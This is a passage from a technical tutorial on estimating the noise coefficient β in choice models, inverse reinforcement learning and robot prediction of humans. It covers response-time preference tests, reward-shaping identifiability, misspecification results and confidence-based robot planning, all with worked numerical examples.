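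Its weakness is that one badly fitted cell determines the result. Bea never takes the train in the rain. If the analyst separates wet from dry mornings but uses a model that ignores the weather, the model gives some probability to a train ride in the rain at any finite β. The ratio P/Q is zero there, so the model explains 0% of her behaviour, although it describes most of her mornings fairly well. In small samples, an option that nobody happened to choose has the same effect. The analyst should therefore use situations with many observed choices and report which cell sets the limit.

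Nascimento links the residual to tests of random utility by showing that the residual grows with the size of the violation. If the two inner shares in the budget example were 60% each, their sum would exceed the 100% limit by 20 points. Among purely residual choosers, the sum could be at most 200%, so at least 20% of behaviour would have to be residual.

### Response times

The methods so far rely on assumptions about noise to infer which option someone prefers. If someone takes the train 60% of the time, a logit analyst concludes that she prefers it. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, explain that without such assumptions, we cannot infer from choice probabilities which option has the higher average utility. The bus might be slightly worse on most days but far better on the rest, so its average utility could be higher.

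Their example is a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20. The person's utility for an amount x is x^α, where α is equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 1.4 each time she chooses. She takes the sure payment 60% of the time, but the lottery's average utility is about 0.05 higher than the sure payment's. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that she prefers the sure payment.

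That conclusion depends on the units of utility. If the analyst replaces each utility with its certainty equivalent, the lottery averages only about 0.88, which is less than the sure payment. Here the chooser "prefers" the option with the higher average utility, and averaging requires a scale for comparing utility at one moment with utility at another.

Response times can provide such a scale. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the time depends only on the size of the utility gap at that moment, and falls as the gap grows. They need no formula for this relationship. Their condition for concluding that a person prefers x to y is that, for every time limit t,

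(probability of choosing x within t) ≥ (probability of choosing y within t).

Suppose two commuters each choose 100 times, taking the train 60 times and the bus 40 times.

| Choices made within | Dora: train | Dora: bus | Ella: train | Ella: bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 seconds | 45 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If the train also leads at the times between these rows, Dora prefers the train, whatever the shape of the noise. Ella's quick choices favour the bus, which suggests that her preference for the bus is strong when she has it. The condition fails for both options, so the analyst cannot say which one she prefers. It also fails for both options with the lottery, so the method gives no answer there instead of the wrong one.

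The proof is short. A choice within time t means that the utility gap was at least some size v, so the early choices show how often large gaps favoured each option. The average gap equals

∫ [P(gap > v) − P(gap < −v)] dv,

with v running from 0 to infinity. If x leads at every time limit, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average gap cannot be negative either.

With stronger assumptions, the analyst can infer which of two options a person prefers without observing a choice between them. Suppose the noise is symmetric and a person chooses z over x 80% of the time and z over y 60% of the time. A logit analyst would infer that y is closer to z, and so better than x. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues instead compare response times when z is chosen. If z wins with probability p, they use the time at the (1 − p)/p percentile, which is the 25th against x and the 67th against y. By symmetry,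 the utility gap at that percentile is exactly twice the average gap, so a longer time means a smaller average gap. If the times are 1.2 seconds against x and 0.9 seconds against y, x is closer to z and therefore better than y. The person chose z over x so often because that comparison had little noise. Shubatt and Yang's work on hard comparisons suggests that such differences in noise are common.

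If the noise has the same distribution in every pair, as in logit and probit, the two observed comparisons determine the exact probability of choosing x over y.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that logit and probit models always satisfy their main condition if response times behave as they assume. Standard drift-diffusion models, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, satisfy it too. An analyst who believes in the logit rule can use this result as a further specification test. If the option she thinks is better trails clearly at some time limit, either the logit rule or the assumption about response times is wrong.

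The assumption that people decide faster when the utility gap is larger should be checked before using the method. It fails if people choose one option out of impulse or habit, because those choices are fast even when the gap is small. It also fails if one option's button is easier to reach. In pooled data, quick people may have different tastes from slow ones. Extra randomness in response times is harmless if it is unrelated to the choice and does not reverse the link between larger gaps and faster decisions.

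The data must include the time of every choice, because the condition covers the whole distribution of times and a mean or median for each option is not enough. Each option in a pair must also be chosen at least occasionally. Early time limits matter most but contain the fewest choices, so a few repetitions per pair will rarely give a conclusive result. Laboratory software and websites can record response times at almost no cost, so they are worth collecting even for an analyst who plans to fit an ordinary logit model.

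## Checking a coefficient inferred by inverse reinforcement learning

To estimate β from someone's journeys through a city, an analyst needs a reward function, the person's discount factor γ, and their expectations about where each action leads. A mistake in any of these can make careful choices look noisy. The model is also harder to check, because standard IRL models can fit nearly any behaviour exactly if the reward function is unrestricted.

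### Hard and soft values

IRL describes behaviour as a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The two most common noisy models both apply the Boltzmann rule to the long-run values Q. They differ in how they calculate the value of the next state, which is a term in Q.

| Model | Value of a state |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule with hard values | max Q(s, a) |
| Maximum causal entropy, with soft values | (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a)) |

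With hard values, the person plans as if she will make no mistakes after the current step, although her later choices are also noisy. Soft values are consistent with that noise.

Suppose a driver can turn left onto a single road home, or right towards a junction with four roads home. All five routes are equally good, and the trip is too short for discounting to matter. With hard values, she turns left half the time, so the single road gets 50% of her trips and each of the others gets 12.5%. With soft values, reaching the junction is worth (ln 4)/β more than reaching the single road, so she turns right 80% of the time and each road gets 20% of her trips.

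In the econometric account, soft values make sense because each road has advantages on a given day that the analyst cannot see, and a driver is more likely to find a good road among four than when there is only one. But if the four "roads" are lanes of the same road, the soft rule has the same flaw as the logit model in the case of McFadden's second bicycle. The choice of rule also affects the inferred reward. An analyst who assumes hard values for a driver who follows the soft rule at β = 1 will conclude that she values the right turn itself at 1.39.

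Brian Ziebart and co-authors derived the soft rule in 2010 without mentioning unseen advantages. They add up each feature of the observed journeys, such as minutes and tolls, with later amounts discounted. Among all policies with the same expected totals, they choose the one whose actions are least predictable, as measured by entropy. The reward weights are the multipliers on the constraints that make the totals match. Rawat and Rust show that the resulting model is equivalent to a dynamic discrete choice model with Gumbel noise, and that maximum likelihood gives the same weights.

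The fitted model therefore reproduces the observed totals even if the reward function is wrong. An analyst who finds that it predicts the right number of minutes and tolls has learned nothing about whether the reward function is right, just as she could learn nothing about the commuter's dislike of rain from average residuals of zero.

In both models, the choices identify only the product of β and the reward, so the analyst still has to set the units of reward.

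### Rewards that no choice can tell apart

In an earlier example, a person with γ = 0.9 and β = 5 chose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.5 at the next step. Waiting was worth 1.35, and she waited about 85% of the time. She would wait just as often if waiting gave a reward of 9 now and −8.5 at the next step, since 9 − 0.9 × 8.5 is also 1.35.

This is an example of reward shaping. Take any reward function r, give every state an arbitrary number h(s), and define

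r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s).

Every Q in state s falls by h(s), so the differences between actions, and therefore the policy, stay the same. This holds for hard and soft values. In the example, h is 10 for the state in which she has waited and 0 elsewhere.

Econometricians usually remove this freedom with an anchor action, whose reward they assume they know in every state. Rawat and Rust describe Lee and co-authors' study of serialised fiction, in which readers can always stop reading and receive a reward of zero from then on. This determines h, so the analyst can separate the pleasure of the next chapter from the hope of better ones later.

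Suppose an analyst watches the person who waits and wrongly sets the anchor to zero at the next step, which has only one action. To explain her waiting, the analyst must conclude that it has an immediate reward of 1.35. The model then predicts that she waits 85% of the time, which is exactly how often she does.

Suppose the delayed reward arrives only half of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.675 to her, less than the 1 she could have now, so she waits 16% of the time. The analyst's model still predicts that she will wait 85% of the time, because it places the whole reward before the step that has become uncertain.

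### Why an unrestricted reward leaves nothing to test

For any policy that gives every action some chance, the analyst can write a reward function that fits it perfectly. With soft values and β = 1, she sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. The probabilities in a state sum to 1, so the soft value of every state is ln 1 = 0. Future states then add nothing to Q, and the model returns the observed policy. Under this reward function, the person gets more reward for the actions she usually takes, much like the version of Bea in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument who got a reward for following her routine.

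*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) points out that the Boltzmann rule with hard values has the same problem. Any such policy is the softmax of some Q, and any Q comes from some reward function. The analyst can find that reward function by subtracting γ times the expected hard value of the next state from each Q-value. A perfect fit is therefore guaranteed in advance, and β is whatever number she chose when she fixed the units.

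A problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 rewards, but shaping makes 100 of them redundant. The four action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the data give 300 free probabilities. The table is for the case where γ and the transition probabilities are known and β is the same in both environments.

| Data and reward function | Free probabilities | Free parameters | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
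| One environment, any reward function | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| One environment, anchor action with reward 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| One environment, reward from 10 features | 300 | 10 | 290 |
| Two environments, any common reward function | 600 | 399 | 201 |
| Two environments, common reward function with anchor | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Two environments, reward from 10 features | 600 | 10 | 590 |

An environment here is a set of transition probabilities. Shaping depends on the expected h of the next state, so a change to the reward that doesn't affect choices in one environment usually affects them in another. If the environments differ enough, the only change that still has no effect is adding the constant in Cao and colleagues' proof, which leaves 399 free parameters.

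With one environment, the anchor gives a unique answer but no test. With two environments, it adds 99 restrictions that the analyst can use to check the assumption that produced the wrong prediction above.

### Fitting and testing the model

The analyst should first restrict the reward function to a few features that she can defend, such as minutes, tolls and left turns. She also needs the transition probabilities, which she can often estimate from the same records, and a value for γ. It is best to take γ from other evidence, because estimating it from the choices uses up at least one restriction.

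She then estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. Recalculating Q for every set of trial weights can be slow, so econometricians often use a shortcut by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller. They first estimate the policy from how often each action is chosen in each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, they can use these shares to calculate, just once, how much of each feature every action leads to in the long run. Estimating the weights is then close to fitting an ordinary logit. The shortcut is less precise because errors in the estimated shares carry over to the weights.

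The analyst can also test the model's specification against those shares. If the model is correct, twice the gap in log-likelihood between the shares and the restricted model should follow a chi-squared distribution with 290 degrees of freedom, so she rejects the model at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds about 331. Many states will have few visits, which makes the chi-squared approximation poor, so she should use a parametric bootstrap that simulates whole journeys.

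Testing 290 restrictions at once takes a lot of data. The constant c from the section on sample size is about 65 for this test, compared with 7.8 for a single restriction. If the analyst suspects that drivers avoid one particular street, she should add a term for that street to the reward function and test only its weight, which could take an eighth as many choices.

She should also keep in mind that the largest residuals may be several junctions away from the missing reward, because a dislike of one street affects every earlier turn that leads to it. If the only way on from a turn passes that street three steps later, a penalty of 1 there lowers the value of the turn by γ³, or 0.73 at γ = 0.9.

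### Testing in a second environment

A road closure, a new bus line or a change in a service's reliability can serve as the second environment if it changes where actions lead but not what people want. The analyst keeps the weights from the old environment, recalculates the values with the new transition probabilities, and predicts the new choices. For the person who waited, about ten choices would be enough to distinguish the predicted 85% from the true 16%.

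If the prediction fails, she can use Swait and Louviere's test to check whether people only became noisier, with the two environments in place of two groups. With 10 features, the test has nine restrictions. If she cannot reject them, a change in β is enough to explain the difference. If she rejects them, the relative weights have changed, and she should suspect the reward function, γ or the transition probabilities.

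Transfer has worked in some demanding cases. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, including Lee and co-authors' work on serialised fiction, in which a model estimated only on a field experiment's control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Such a prediction is much stronger evidence for a reward function than a good fit to the original data.

In another experiment, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A method that learned by imitation failed completely because the reward it had inferred depended on how the undamaged body moved. A method that separates the reward from a learned shaping term inferred a reward that let the robot learn a new crawl. The proof that this separation works assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the reward depends only on the state. These conditions seldom hold when people pay for what they choose.

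### Observations missing from the record

The restriction counts assume that each choice depends only on the recorded state. This assumption is testable even if the reward function is unrestricted.

A hypothetical doctor decides every morning whether to give a patient a drug. She gives it when a blood test is bad and withholds it otherwise, with 95% accuracy. The test is bad on half of all mornings, but the hospital's records omit the result. To an analyst with only these records, she appears to choose by coin toss. If the analyst fits a model that rates the drug above no drug, the estimated β will be 0.

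If the state contains everything that matters, earlier actions should not help predict the next one. The analyst can check this by adding the previous action to the model and seeing whether its coefficient differs from zero. If the test result stays the same from one day to the next 90% of the time, the doctor repeats her previous decision on 82% of mornings, whereas the model predicts 50%. About 16 separate pairs of mornings would give 80% power to detect the difference.

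A rejection could also mean that the doctor follows habits or, if the data cover several doctors, that some prescribe the drug more readily than others. The test has no power if one day's blood result is unrelated to the next day's, since yesterday's decision then contains no information about today's result. The analyst would need to find the missing results or show the doctor the same case twice.

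Standard dynamic choice models assume that unrecorded influences on choice are independent over time, given the recorded state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say researchers make it for computational reasons. Methods that allow for persistent influences exist but are slow.

A person can also see everything in the record and still wrongly predict what will happen next. Many recent IRL methods learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating their probabilities, but they still implicitly assume that the person's expectations match the real frequencies. If a driver wrongly believes that the bridge is usually blocked, her detours will look like noise or a dislike of bridges.

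### Which errors change the ranking of plans

Skalse and Abate ask which mistakes in the assumed behavioural model leave the inferred reward good enough to use. They define a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The analyst assumes the model f, while the person follows g. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward function R̂ such that f(R̂) = g(R), where R is the true reward function.

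They call f robust to g if this R̂ is always equivalent to R. Under their stricter standard, R̂ and R are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order by expected discounted reward. Under the weaker one, they only need to have the same optimal policies. The model f must also lead to an equivalent reward when it is the correct model, and it must be able to produce every policy that g can.

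| Assumed model | What the person may do instead | What stays correct |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, hard values | Follow the same rule with another β | The ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann, hard values | Take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | The optimal policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | Follow the same rule with another weight on entropy | The ranking of all policies |
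| Perfect optimality | Nothing else | – |
| Any of the three | Use another γ or other transition probabilities | Neither, in general |

The proof uses the fact that only three kinds of change to a reward function preserve the ranking of policies. The analyst can multiply every reward by a positive number, apply shaping, or move reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average. An analyst who assumes β = 1 for a person with β = 3 infers rewards three times too large, which does not affect the ranking. But shaping depends on γ, and the average over next states depends on the transition probabilities. If the analyst has either of these wrong, a change that preserves the ranking in her model can alter it for the person.

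In the second row, the Boltzmann model finds a person's optimal policy as long as she takes the best action most often in every state. This holds even if she makes more mistakes when she is tired or when options are hard to compare. But the model may rank the other policies incorrectly, because the result in the first row requires the same β everywhere.

A driver who follows the soft rule can violate even the weaker condition. If the single road on the left is better by 1 than each of the four roads on the right, and β = 1, she turns right 60% of the time because there are more roads there. An analyst who assumes hard values will conclude that turning right is better.

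None of this makes an estimate of β more trustworthy. A wrong β is harmless to the ranking only because the reward can grow or shrink to compensate. β does matter when the analyst fixes the size of the rewards and has little data. Suppose she knows that someone prefers either the train or the bus by one unit of reward, considers both equally likely at first, and then sees the person take the train three times and the bus twice. She should be 73% sure that the person prefers the train if she uses β = 1, and 95% sure if she uses β = 3.

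### Small errors in γ and in the transitions

The estimate of β can depend heavily on the assumed γ. An example is the earlier case of the person who waits 85% of the time for a reward of 1.5, assuming the analyst knows both rewards.

| Assumed γ | Modelled gap in favour of waiting | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.35 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 35 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |

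Every row except the last fits her choices perfectly. As the assumed γ falls, she at first appears increasingly reliable, because she keeps choosing correctly between options that seem almost equal. Once γ falls below two thirds, she appears to choose at random. Analysts who report a β inferred from sequential choices should therefore always report the γ they assumed.

The inferred reward can also be badly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no standard with a distance between reward functions. To compute it, Skalse and Abate remove the effects of shaping and of moving reward between next states, scale what remains to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite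 orders. Almost all pairs have a distance close to 0.5, so an inferred reward that far from the true one is about as useful as a random one. A small distance guarantees that a person who follows the wrong reward function will lose little.

They prove that if the analyst's γ differs at all from the person's, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. For example, the person who waits has a γ of 0.9, but the analyst assumes 0.89 and does not know what reward waiting brings now or later. All three reward functions below fit the choices exactly, because each makes waiting worth 1.35 at γ = 0.89.

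| Inferred reward now | Inferred reward at the next step | Value of waiting at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 1.37 |
| 8.9 | −8.48 | 1.27 |
| 89 | −98.48 | 0.37 |

At the correct γ, the last reward function makes waiting worse than taking 1 now, although she prefers to wait. If the error in γ were smaller, the rewards would have to be larger to produce the same reversal, but the data do not limit their size.

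The harm depends on how the analyst uses the inferred reward function. If she plans for this person with the same wrong γ she used to infer it, she will still recommend waiting. She will go wrong if she combines it with a better estimate of γ or reads it as a description of what the person enjoys.

Their result for the transition probabilities is just as severe, and they illustrate it with a grid on which a person can move in four directions. On slippery ground, a step to the right takes her right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1, so we can't distinguish them from her behaviour on slippery ground. On dry ground, where she always moves straight, the first gives her 1 for going right and the second gives her −1.

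They also prove that tiny changes in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. At β = 1, a person who prefers the train by 0.001 takes it 50.025% of the time, and a person who prefers the bus by 0.001 takes the train 49.975% of the time. Their rankings are opposite, but no realistic amount of data would be enough to tell them apart. Ruling out very small reward functions does not solve the problem, because a large one can consist almost entirely of shaping. This is an extreme form of the low statistical power that analysts face when they study people with a low β.

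### People who do not discount exponentially

With a constant discount factor γ, a person who prefers one plan to another today will still prefer it tomorrow if nothing changes. Many studies find that people instead discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), so their preferences can reverse as time passes.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership that costs 1. Exercising costs 16 at the next step and brings benefits worth 30 at the step after that. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she doesn't exercise.

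Suppose she does this every time, and an analyst who knows the rewards fits the Boltzmann rule with hard values and a constant γ. For every γ, at least one of her two choices looks like a mistake. The best fit is γ = 0 with β of about 0.2, which puts the probability that she buys the membership at only 45%, although she always buys it. Her behaviour contains no randomness, but the fitted parameters imply that she is short-sighted and very noisy.

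The analyst could detect the problem from the residuals, which always have the same sign at the gym's front desk. Replacing γ with hyperbolic weights would fix the fit in this example because the analyst knows the rewards. When the rewards are unknown, Skalse and Abate show that observing someone who discounts non-exponentially is not generally enough to identify the correct optimal policy. Even the meaning of "optimal" is unclear for the gym member, since her earlier and later preferences conflict.

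### Simulated people with known biases

Nobody knows a real person's reward function, so researchers usually simulate people to measure the error in an inferred one. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) changed one part of their simulated people's calculation of long-run values at a time. Some overestimated their control over events, some were too optimistic or too pessimistic, and others disliked losses or cared too little about the future.

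They generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and 64 possible reward functions. For each journey of up to 30 steps, they calculated the exact posterior probability of the true reward function and used its negative logarithm as the score. If all 64 are equally likely beforehand, an analyst who learns nothing scores ln 64, or 4.16.

When the analyst knew the bias, every kind of bias except the one based on dislike of losses could, at some strength, make people's preferences easier to infer than those of perfectly rational people. In one example from the paper, a driver who plans far ahead merges onto a road in the same way whether she likes high or low speeds. A driver who doesn't plan far ahead starts to overtake on the right if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so the analyst can infer her preference from her behaviour.

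Noise can help inference for the same reason. In the random environments, the rewards of people who followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 10 were among the easiest to infer. A noisy chooser makes more mistakes when the actions are close in value, so her choices show how much better the best action is, whereas a perfect chooser's show only which action is best.

The results were much worse when the analyst treated a biased person as merely noisy. In some cases she would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep her prior beliefs. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed only noise. This supports trying a few plausible biases before accepting a low β, although simulations cannot show which biases real people have or how often they combine.

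There are other ways to deal with an unknown bias, but none is a complete solution. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) report that Rohin Shah and co-authors tried to learn the behavioural model from data in a separate step and ran into significant practical difficulties. Rachel Freedman and co-authors found that a wrong assumption about which options the person could choose from can be catastrophic.

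A wrong model of preference causes similar trouble when people compare short clips of behaviour instead of acting themselves. The usual approach applies the logit rule to the total reward in each clip. Suppose the reward is −1 per minute until a car gets home. One ten-minute clip shows the car driving towards home, and another shows it driving away. Both total −10, so the model predicts an even split for every β, although most people would prefer the clip of the car driving towards home. W. Bradley Knox and co-authors proposed in 2022 that people respond instead to regret, which is how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. They found that regret predicted human preferences better than total reward did.

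### Why the proofs look worse than the experiments

Some applications of IRL have succeeded. Rawat and Rust report that a model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out routes, and that Google Maps improved its measure of route quality by 16 to 24% with a reward function inferred from 110 million trips. The analysts in these cases cannot have known every driver's γ exactly, yet the proofs show that any error in γ can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

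Both can be true because Skalse and Abate prove results about the worst case. A single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if the method works for nearly all others. In the example with γ = 0.89, the damaging reward function had a reward of 89 for waiting and then a penalty of 98. If the analyst knows that waiting has no reward, only the first row of the table remains, and the same small error in γ makes her estimate of the later reward 1.52 instead of 1.5, an error of about 1%.

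Applications also tend to measure success differently. Every reward function in that table predicts the observed choices perfectly, so a test on held-out routes in the same city would not distinguish between them. A reward function could predict those routes well and still fail if the roads changed.

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward (*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, 2022). They also gave conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. The main condition is that the log-likelihood curves sharply enough around its peak in every direction.

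Skalse and Abate object that Hong and co-authors do not establish whether this condition usually holds. They also object to the assumption of a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems do not have, and to measuring error as the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. Doubling every reward produces a large distance but does not change the ranking, while two tiny reward functions with opposite rankings are close together.

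The condition fails for an unrestricted reward function, because shaping changes the rewards without changing the likelihood. With 10 features, the analyst can check the curvature near her estimate by putting the features in comparable units, calculating the matrix J from the section on maximum likelihood, and looking at its smallest eigenvalue. If it is close to zero, some combination of weights barely affects the fit, and a small error in γ or in the noise could change that combination a great deal. She then needs a second environment or a good reason to fix one of the weights.

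In *Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Problems under Local Misspecification* (2019), Federico Bugni and Takuya Ura studied estimators for dynamic choice models that are slightly wrong. These estimators start from observed choice shares, as Hotz and Miller's does, and then update the policy and the weights in turn. Slight misspecification can bias them, and running more updates does not change its effect in large samples.

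The more useful check is to refit the model with several plausible values of γ and of the transition probabilities, and compare the resulting values of β and recommended plans. Restricting the reward function makes these results more stable, but this only helps if the true reward function meets the restrictions. For example, an analyst whose reward function omits drivers' dislike of a particular street may get nearly the same low β for every γ she tries.

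## Monitoring the coefficient while choices arrive

The checks so far assume that the analyst has a finished record of choices. A robot that shares a room with people cannot wait for one, because it has to predict their next steps as they move. Some robotics researchers therefore update β after every action and treat a fall in β as a sign that their model no longer fits the person's behavior.

### β as confidence in a model

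Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed this idea for a small quadcopter flying through a room where someone is walking. Their model assumes that she is heading for a known goal, and applies the Boltzmann rule to each step with

Q = −(length of the step) − (distance from the goal after the step).

Suppose the goal is five metres away. At β = 10, a one-metre step towards it is roughly 60,000 times as likely as a one-metre step to the side. At β = 0.05, it is only about 6% more likely. A single step to the side therefore makes the high values of β very improbable.

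After each step, the robot updates its belief about β with Bayes' rule:

new belief in β ∝ P(observed step | β) × old belief in β.

Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values of β, evenly spaced on a log scale, were enough to do much better than a fixed β. The robot averages its predictions over its belief about β. When low values of β become likely, the predicted positions spread out and the robot keeps further away. It rejects any route on which the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 1%.

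They call β "model confidence", because a person who looks irrational may just be avoiding an obstacle that the robot does not know about. To test the method, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a quadcopter flying past them, with β updated, fixed at 0.05, or fixed at 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, updating β generally kept the robot further from them and got it to its destination sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the robot that updated β was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recordings, the comparison could not show how people would react to the robot.

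Other papers have adapted the method. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) gives each person a separate β. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) reports that five values of β and the last two time steps can be enough. Its β scale is reversed, so an infinite β means that the prediction model has no influence.

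### A filter worked by hand

Suppose a model rates the train one unit above the bus every morning, and an analyst considers only two values of β, 3 and 0.5, equally likely at first. The probability of choosing the train is 0.953 if β = 3 and 0.622 if β = 0.5. Each train ride multiplies the odds in favour of β = 3 by 1.53, and each bus ride multiplies the odds in favour of β = 0.5 by about 8.

| Choice | Probability of β = 0.5 afterwards |
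|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 |
| Train | 0.40 |
| Train | 0.30 |
| Bus | 0.77 |
| Train | 0.69 |
| Bus | 0.95 |

The order of the choices affects the intermediate values but not the final one. The 0.95 also comes from comparing only the two values the analyst allowed. The best-fitting value is ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

These choices could have come from a careless commuter, or from Bea, who always takes the bus in the rain, if two of the five mornings were wet. The filter gives 0.95 in both cases. A low-β alarm therefore shows only that the model predicts the person's choices poorly. That is enough for a quadcopter, which should keep its distance in either case, but not for an analyst who wants to learn what the person values.

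### Estimating goals and confidence together

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, applied the idea to a robot arm that learns what someone wants when she pushes it. Their 2020 paper added full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm along a path. The robot does not know the person's objective, so it has to infer the weights w on the path's features along with β. If Φ(path) lists features such as the total distance from the table, the model is

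P(path | w, β) ∝ exp(−β × w·Φ(path)),

where w·Φ(path) is the path's total cost. After each demonstration, the robot multiplies its belief in every pair (w, β) by this probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The vector w is restricted to length 1 so that the robot cannot shrink w instead of β when it cannot explain a person's behavior.

For each candidate objective w, the robot finds the most probable β given that w, and it raises a flag only if all these values are below a threshold. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations. When the flag is raised, the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input. Averaging over β gives some protection even without a flag, because at β = 0 a path has the same probability under every objective, so the demonstration does not change the robot's belief about w.

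Normalizing P(path | w, β) would require the robot to sum over every possible path, which is not feasible. The researchers instead used a sample of 1,500 paths, each optimal for some random set of weights. They also limited the robot to 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, which leaves 171 pairs to update. They acknowledge that their way of sampling paths has no theoretical justification, though it worked well in practice. The sample also affects what β means, because the same demonstration would look more precise and get a higher β if the sample contained more bad paths.

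### Demonstrations and physical corrections

In the case studies, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: the arm's speed, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Feature in the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | 10 of 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right objective |
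| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for every objective |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave a high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | One demonstration was unclear, but all 12 together favoured the right objective |

In the third row, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The alarm would not go off on those demonstrations, and the robot would confidently learn the wrong goal.

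The fourth row shows a different problem. The model adds up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the path it rates best lowers the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. Bobu and colleagues describe these demonstrations as noisy, but people departed from the model in the same direction, so a wrong functional form seems a better explanation than noise.

The joint update is too slow for corrections, which the robot has to interpret while the person is still pushing. Bobu and colleagues therefore derive a shortcut. They assume that she decides which features to change and then tries to do so with little effort. Let u be her push, u* the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, k the number of dimensions of the push, and λ the weight on effort. The logarithm of the probability of her push is then approximately

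(k/2) ln β − βλ(|u|² − |u*|²) + constant,

which is highest at

β = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)].

Suppose k = 7, one for each joint of the arm, λ = 1 and |u|² = 5. If |u*|² is 4.5, she pushed almost as efficiently as possible and β is 7. If |u*|² is 1.5, β is 1. Pushing the arm straight down brings the cup closer to the table efficiently. Someone trying to turn the cup upright may also bring it closer, but inefficiently.

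The robot converts β into a probability q that its model explains the correction. To do this, it uses data from people whom the researchers had told which feature to correct. It then updates the weights by

new w = old w − α × q × (change in features),

where α sets the speed of learning. Earlier methods assume q = 1 and so learn from every push.

In data from 12 more people, β was significantly higher when the model contained the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). It was close to 0 when the model lacked that feature, and varied widely when the model contained it, depending on how well people pushed. A clumsy push to correct a feature in the model can therefore look like an attempt to correct one that is missing.

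The researchers then ran a user study with 12 participants and four tasks. In two tasks, participants had to move the cup closer to the table, and in the other two they had to turn it upright. The robot's model included the relevant feature in one task of each pair but not the other. Each participant did every task with both a fixed-β robot and one that estimated β, in random order.

| Measure | Feature in the model | Feature missing |
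|---|---|---|
| Difference between the features of the actual and desired paths | No significant difference (p = 0.999) | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with estimated β (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. This fits the method, which can stop the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it the missing feature. The study was small, though, and the researchers had calibrated q on the same kinds of correction.

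### Why a high β can also mislead

Bobu and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish a faulty set of objectives from a faulty Boltzmann rule. Their biggest concern is that a rich set of objectives can make a missing objective look like slight noise.

For example, suppose someone makes five choices for a reason that the model leaves out, and the model contains 20 irrelevant yes-or-no features. If each feature is as random as a coin toss, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them matches all five choices, in which case β will be high. After 15 choices, the chance of a match falls to about 1 in 800.

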